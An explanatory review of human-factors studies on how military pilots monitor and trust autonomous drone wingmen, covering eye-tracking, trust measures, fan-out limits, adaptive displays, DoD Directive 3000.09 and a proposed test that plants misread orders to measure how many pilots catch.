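Pilots can answer with an eye movement instead of speaking. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness While Controlling* with five professional military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,265 helicopter hours. The pilots sat in a single-seat attack helicopter simulator and gave tasks to drones through touchscreens. The right-hand screen showed which task to assign, such as "White Attack V9", where White is a drone and V9 is a target.

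The sequence had 44 tasks and built up from one drone to seven. Eight times, the pilot read a text instruction to look at a particular drone on the map. The researchers measured how long the pilot's eyes took to settle on the right drone after leaving the text.

| Drones | Timed looks | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
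| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

None of the differences between these rows is statistically significant. Shillig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pilots can keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected, mainly because the median was higher with three drones than with two. But with four drones it fell almost to the two-drone level, which is hard to explain if pilots reach their limit at two. The rows with three and four drones contain only thirteen looks in total.

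The researchers attribute some very slow looks in the two-drone row to too little training, and say the change from two to three drones would be significant without those looks. They may be right, but removing awkward results after seeing them weakens the test.

The paths of the pilots' eyes are more informative than the averages. When pilots knew where a drone was, they looked near it almost at once, but when they were less sure, they often looked first at a different drone, frequently one they had dealt with recently. In one case, a pilot looked near two targets and a waypoint before finding White, all within half a second. The delay is trivial, but a pilot who confuses two wingmen could send an order to the wrong one.

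The measure has other limits. The clock starts when the eyes move, so it doesn't count the time a pilot spends thinking before looking. The pilots also had no flying to do. A quick look shows only that the pilot knows where the wingman is, because a pilot could find a wingman over the wrong northern area just as fast as one over the right area.

### Watching attention in real flight

Eye tracking can also show how pilots divide their attention over a whole mission, although the airliner studies found that looking at something doesn't prove a pilot understands it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports recordings of gaze and head position made in real aircraft during air combat manoeuvres. DARPA funded part of the research.

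The flights simulated an autopilot controlling the aircraft while participants did other combat tasks. They had to watch the autopilot for safety without neglecting those tasks. They flew with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention. With the system, their overall task performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

Few studies in this field expose people to the forces of real combat manoeuvres. But the participants were aboard the aircraft the autopilot appeared to control, so they could feel its turns, which a pilot can't do with a wingman.

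The rise in trust is good only if the participants had trusted the autopilot too little before. The better task performance is also ambiguous, because people can do more of their other work by watching the autopilot less. To find out whether participants are dividing their attention better or neglecting the autopilot, a tester would have to make the autopilot fail occasionally and count how many failures they catch.

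Workload ratings are similarly ambiguous. The usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A pilot who has stopped checking the wingman may report a low workload. People usually fill in the questionnaire after the mission, so the ratings can also fail to show a thirty-second period when the pilot could not cope.

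### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the others

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues used a cockpit simulator to study how thirteen experienced fighter pilots react when one of several drones makes a mistake (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). They were testing an earlier laboratory finding that errors by one automated aid can reduce people's trust in reliable ones beside it.

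Each pilot flew six scenarios with four CCAs. All four CCAs were reliable in two scenarios, and one CCA made an error in each of the other four scenarios. The pilots had to watch for and report errors, then choose one CCA to strike a ground target. That choice measures a pilot's trust in a CCA more directly than a questionnaire does.

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper, evidently describes the same experiment while it was under way. The faulty drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager (a controller who directs aircraft) pointed it out over the headset. Pilots then rated how much they trusted each drone and how mentally demanding it had been to use.

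The error did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones. The faulty drone increased their workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more tended to report less workload from it. Lyons told Dolan that this was one study with "a pretty small sample size" and that others need to repeat it. With thirteen pilots, a moderate drop in trust in the other drones could easily have gone undetected.

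It is sensible for a pilot to keep trusting the other three drones when only one has a fault. But wingmen with the same software are likely to misread "northern area" in the same way, and the pilot should then trust all of them less with that order. The experiment does not show whether pilots would make this distinction, because a drone that lags in formation looks as if it has an individual fault.

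### Trust measured minute by minute

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, presented at I/ITSEC, Scielzo and Lin (2025) measured trust during and after a simulated mission. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator with a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences.

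Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. In each mission, they had to sort five radar contacts into real targets and decoys, using a confidence score that combined the CCAs' sensor data. The system recommended an attack when the score was above 80%. The researchers made some scores misleading, but participants could check them against the data from individual CCAs. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participants had to steer around them.

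Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. They appropriately trusted the system more when it was more accurate. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad ones.

However, after participants destroyed a target or dismissed a decoy, a message told them whether they had been right, and the averages give more weight to ratings made soon after such a message. The result shows that people lower their trust after learning of a mistake, but a pilot in flight may not get that feedback.

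Scielzo and Lin also suggest that recommendations early in a mission set the level of trust, which then changed little. This needs checking, because the paper's design table and text are inconsistent about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions.

The live trust ratings did not significantly predict participants' performance, but scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission did, correlating at 0.41 with correct identifications and 0.48 with following recommendations. These correlations don't show that trust improved performance, because good recommendations would raise both trust and the number of correct identifications.

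The researchers also tried to measure trust through heart rate. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wrist sensor, and only the pilots' data were usable. Heart rate around the messages differed from heart rate during the rest of the mission by only about 7% of its normal variation. With many readings, such a small difference can be statistically significant, but it is far too small to show what a pilot feels at a given moment.

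Participants had the extra work of avoiding boats. Those who reported a higher workload did worse in one of the four missions, but reported workload had no clear relationship to performance in the other three. Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding the boats was not demanding enough.

### How many wingmen one pilot can follow

None of these studies establishes a maximum number of wingmen. The helicopter study varied the number of drones but produced no significant differences. The two fighter-simulator studies always used four, so they show that pilots can attempt a mission with four, but not whether they would do better with three or worse with five. The Iowa flights concerned the participants' own aircraft.

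Researchers sometimes estimate a limit, which they call fan-out, from the time each machine needs:

number of wingmen = (time unattended + time per check) / time per check

In an invented example, a wingman needs six seconds of attention and can then go unattended for 54 seconds. A full-time operator could handle ten such wingmen, but a fighter pilot who can spare only twelve seconds a minute could handle two. If clearer displays cut each check to three seconds, the pilot could handle four.

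The formula assumes that the wingmen need attention at different times. If jamming affects all of them at once, the last has to wait until the pilot has dealt with the others. The formula also counts the checks a pilot has time to make without measuring whether each check reveals a misread order, so the number of wingmen a pilot can stay aware of could be lower than the formula gives.

The number of wingmen a pilot can follow will also depend on the task. Four on well-separated patrols may be easier to follow than two in a fight. Earlier studies of people actively controlling drones often found a maximum of about four. Pilots should be able to manage more with task-based guidance, though flying a fighter at the same time should reduce the number. Publishing how many misread orders pilots catch with one, two, four and eight wingmen would be more useful than looking for a single maximum.

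### Displays that change with the pilot

Scielzo and Lin want to use live measures of the pilot's trust to control the display. The tablet might show more about the wingman's uncertainty if the pilot seems to trust it too much, and more of the wingman's reasons if the pilot seems to trust it too little. The interface could also change how much the wingman does by itself. A similar display could respond to the pilot's workload, for example by hiding minor details during a fight. Their experiment measured trust but did not test a display that changed with it.

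The main objection is that a changing display is harder to read. If the software moves or hides the fuel figure when workload rises, the pilot has to search for it while already busy. A missing warning also becomes ambiguous, because either nothing is wrong or the software has hidden the warning.

Measurement errors make this worse. Suppose a pilot trusts the wingman too much 10% of the time, and a sensor classifies the pilot's trust correctly 80% of the time, whether or not that trust is excessive. The sensor will correctly report too much trust in 8% of checks and wrongly report it in 18%. If the display changes after each such report, about seven in ten changes would be unnecessary.

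Even with a perfect measure of the pilot's trust, the software would need a measure of the wingman's current reliability. A pilot is right to distrust a wingman with a bad radar, and more reassurance would do harm. The software may have data on the radar fault, but it can't detect when it has misread an order.

A safer design would keep the task, area, fuel and warnings in fixed places and reserve one space for details that change. The software could base the changes on the wingman's known weaknesses, such as poor radar coverage, which are easier to measure than the pilot's trust. A fair test would compare a changing display with a fixed one that contains the same information. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra information rather than the changes.

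### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The official US yardstick is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It states that the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system must:

- be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions are the operator's and which are the system's
- "provide transparent feedback on system status"
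- give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The wording on feedback has changed. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in a version amended in 2017, asked for "traceable" feedback instead.

Another rule is more relevant to misread orders. A system must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The directive also lists faulty human-machine interaction as a possible cause of failure, so a strike on the wrong target can be a failure even if every part of the wingman works.

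The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, and its interface rules concern decisions about attacking targets. It isn't mainly meant to prevent errors such as an armed wingman watching the wrong area without firing, though these may cause serious trouble for the pilot.

Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must approve them and verify that the interface meets the requirements. If a wingman attacks only targets its pilot has selected, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous and doesn't require this review. The interface rules and the requirement for realistic testing still apply.

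The directive may soon change. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on the military use of AI on 5 June 2026, which orders an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 2023 version as then current. The deadline was 3 September, but there appears to be no public record of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available guide, though it may no longer be in force.

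### Planting misread orders

The directive sets no pass mark for a "readily understandable" interface. A tester can set one by deliberately making the wingman misread some orders and counting how many of the errors pilots catch.

| Requirement in the directive | What the tester could measure |
|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface | Misread orders caught, and correct ones wrongly rejected |
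| Feedback on status is transparent | Planted faults caught, such as a weak radar |
| Procedures for switching functions off are clear | Time from noticing an error to stopping the wingman |
| Attacks match the operator's intentions | Planted wrong targets that the pilot approves |

The test needs fully trained pilots flying a simulated fighter, with radio calls, enemy aircraft and jamming. Before each order, a briefing card gives the pilot the intended result, such as watching the airspace twenty miles north of the fighter, so the tester has a record of what the order should mean. The pilot then enters the order as usual.

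To plant an error, the tester changes the task inside the wingman's software, for example from that airspace to the planned box. The restatement, the map and the flight path must then all show the planned box. If only the flight path changed, the display would be wrong too, and the test would no longer measure whether an accurate display reveals a misreading.

The wingman's errors should be ones the real software could make: a wrong area, a different base, a similar target, or an attack in place of an inspection. Pilots should know that errors are possible, but not how many there will be or when. They must not be able to predict an error from the wording of an order, so each kind of order should sometimes be misread and sometimes not. If a pilot enters the wrong order, the tester should count that mistake separately.

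### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, twenty pilots each give 50 orders with each of three displays. The software misreads one order in ten, so for each display it misreads 100 orders and reads 900 correctly. The first display shows only "accepted". The second adds a restatement of the order and a map preview. The third shows "accepted" and an instruction to check every order. The results are made up.

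| | "Accepted" only | Restatement and map | "Check this order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread orders caught, of 100 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct orders rejected, of 900 | 18 | 45 | 180 |
| Median time to catch an error | 95 s | 6 s | 40 s |
| Distance flown by then at 480 knots | 12.7 nautical miles | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Ability to tell the two apart (d′) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The warning to check every order more than doubles the number of errors caught, from 20 to 50. But the pilots also reject ten times as many correct orders, because the warning has made them more suspicious without giving them anything to check. The last row shows this, using a standard measure from signal detection theory:

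d′ = z(share of misread orders caught) − z(share of correct orders rejected)

Here z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means pilots can't tell misread orders from correct ones. For the display with the restatement and map, the shares are 80% and 5%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

The times cover only errors that pilots caught. When the display showed only "accepted", pilots missed 80 misread orders, so its time of 95 seconds makes it look better than it is. The tester should also report how many errors pilots caught before the wingman did something irreversible, such as switching on its radar.

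The 80% catch rate is a rough estimate. If all 100 results were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. But each pilot contributes five results, and a careful pilot may succeed all five times. If results from the same pilot are moderately alike, the range widens to about 68% to 88%.

The pass mark should be much stricter for attack orders. To show with 95% confidence that pilots catch at least 95% of wrong targets, a test would need 59 planted errors with no misses, again assuming independent results. If pilots missed one, the test would need more planted errors.

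The error rate in the test also matters, because real software should misread far fewer orders than the one in ten misread there. Suppose it misread one in a hundred and pilots performed as they did in the test. Out of 10,000 orders, they would catch 80 of the 100 misread ones and reject 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one rejection in seven would be justified, compared with nearly two in three during the test, and pilots might stop taking their doubts seriously.

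Pilots would probably also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Testing this thoroughly would take many orders. If the wingman misreads one order in a hundred, the twenty pilots would each have to give 500 orders to produce 100 misread orders in total. A shorter test is to have each pilot give 50 orders that the wingman reads correctly, then one that it misreads. Twenty such trials are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but they would reveal a large drop.

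The tester can repeat the main test with different numbers of wingmen, keeping the pilot's other work the same, to see where the catch rate falls. The directive also requires further testing when a system changes, so the tester should repeat the main test when a wingman gets new autonomy software. The new version may misread different orders than the old one did, and pilots may have learned to look only for the old mistakes.
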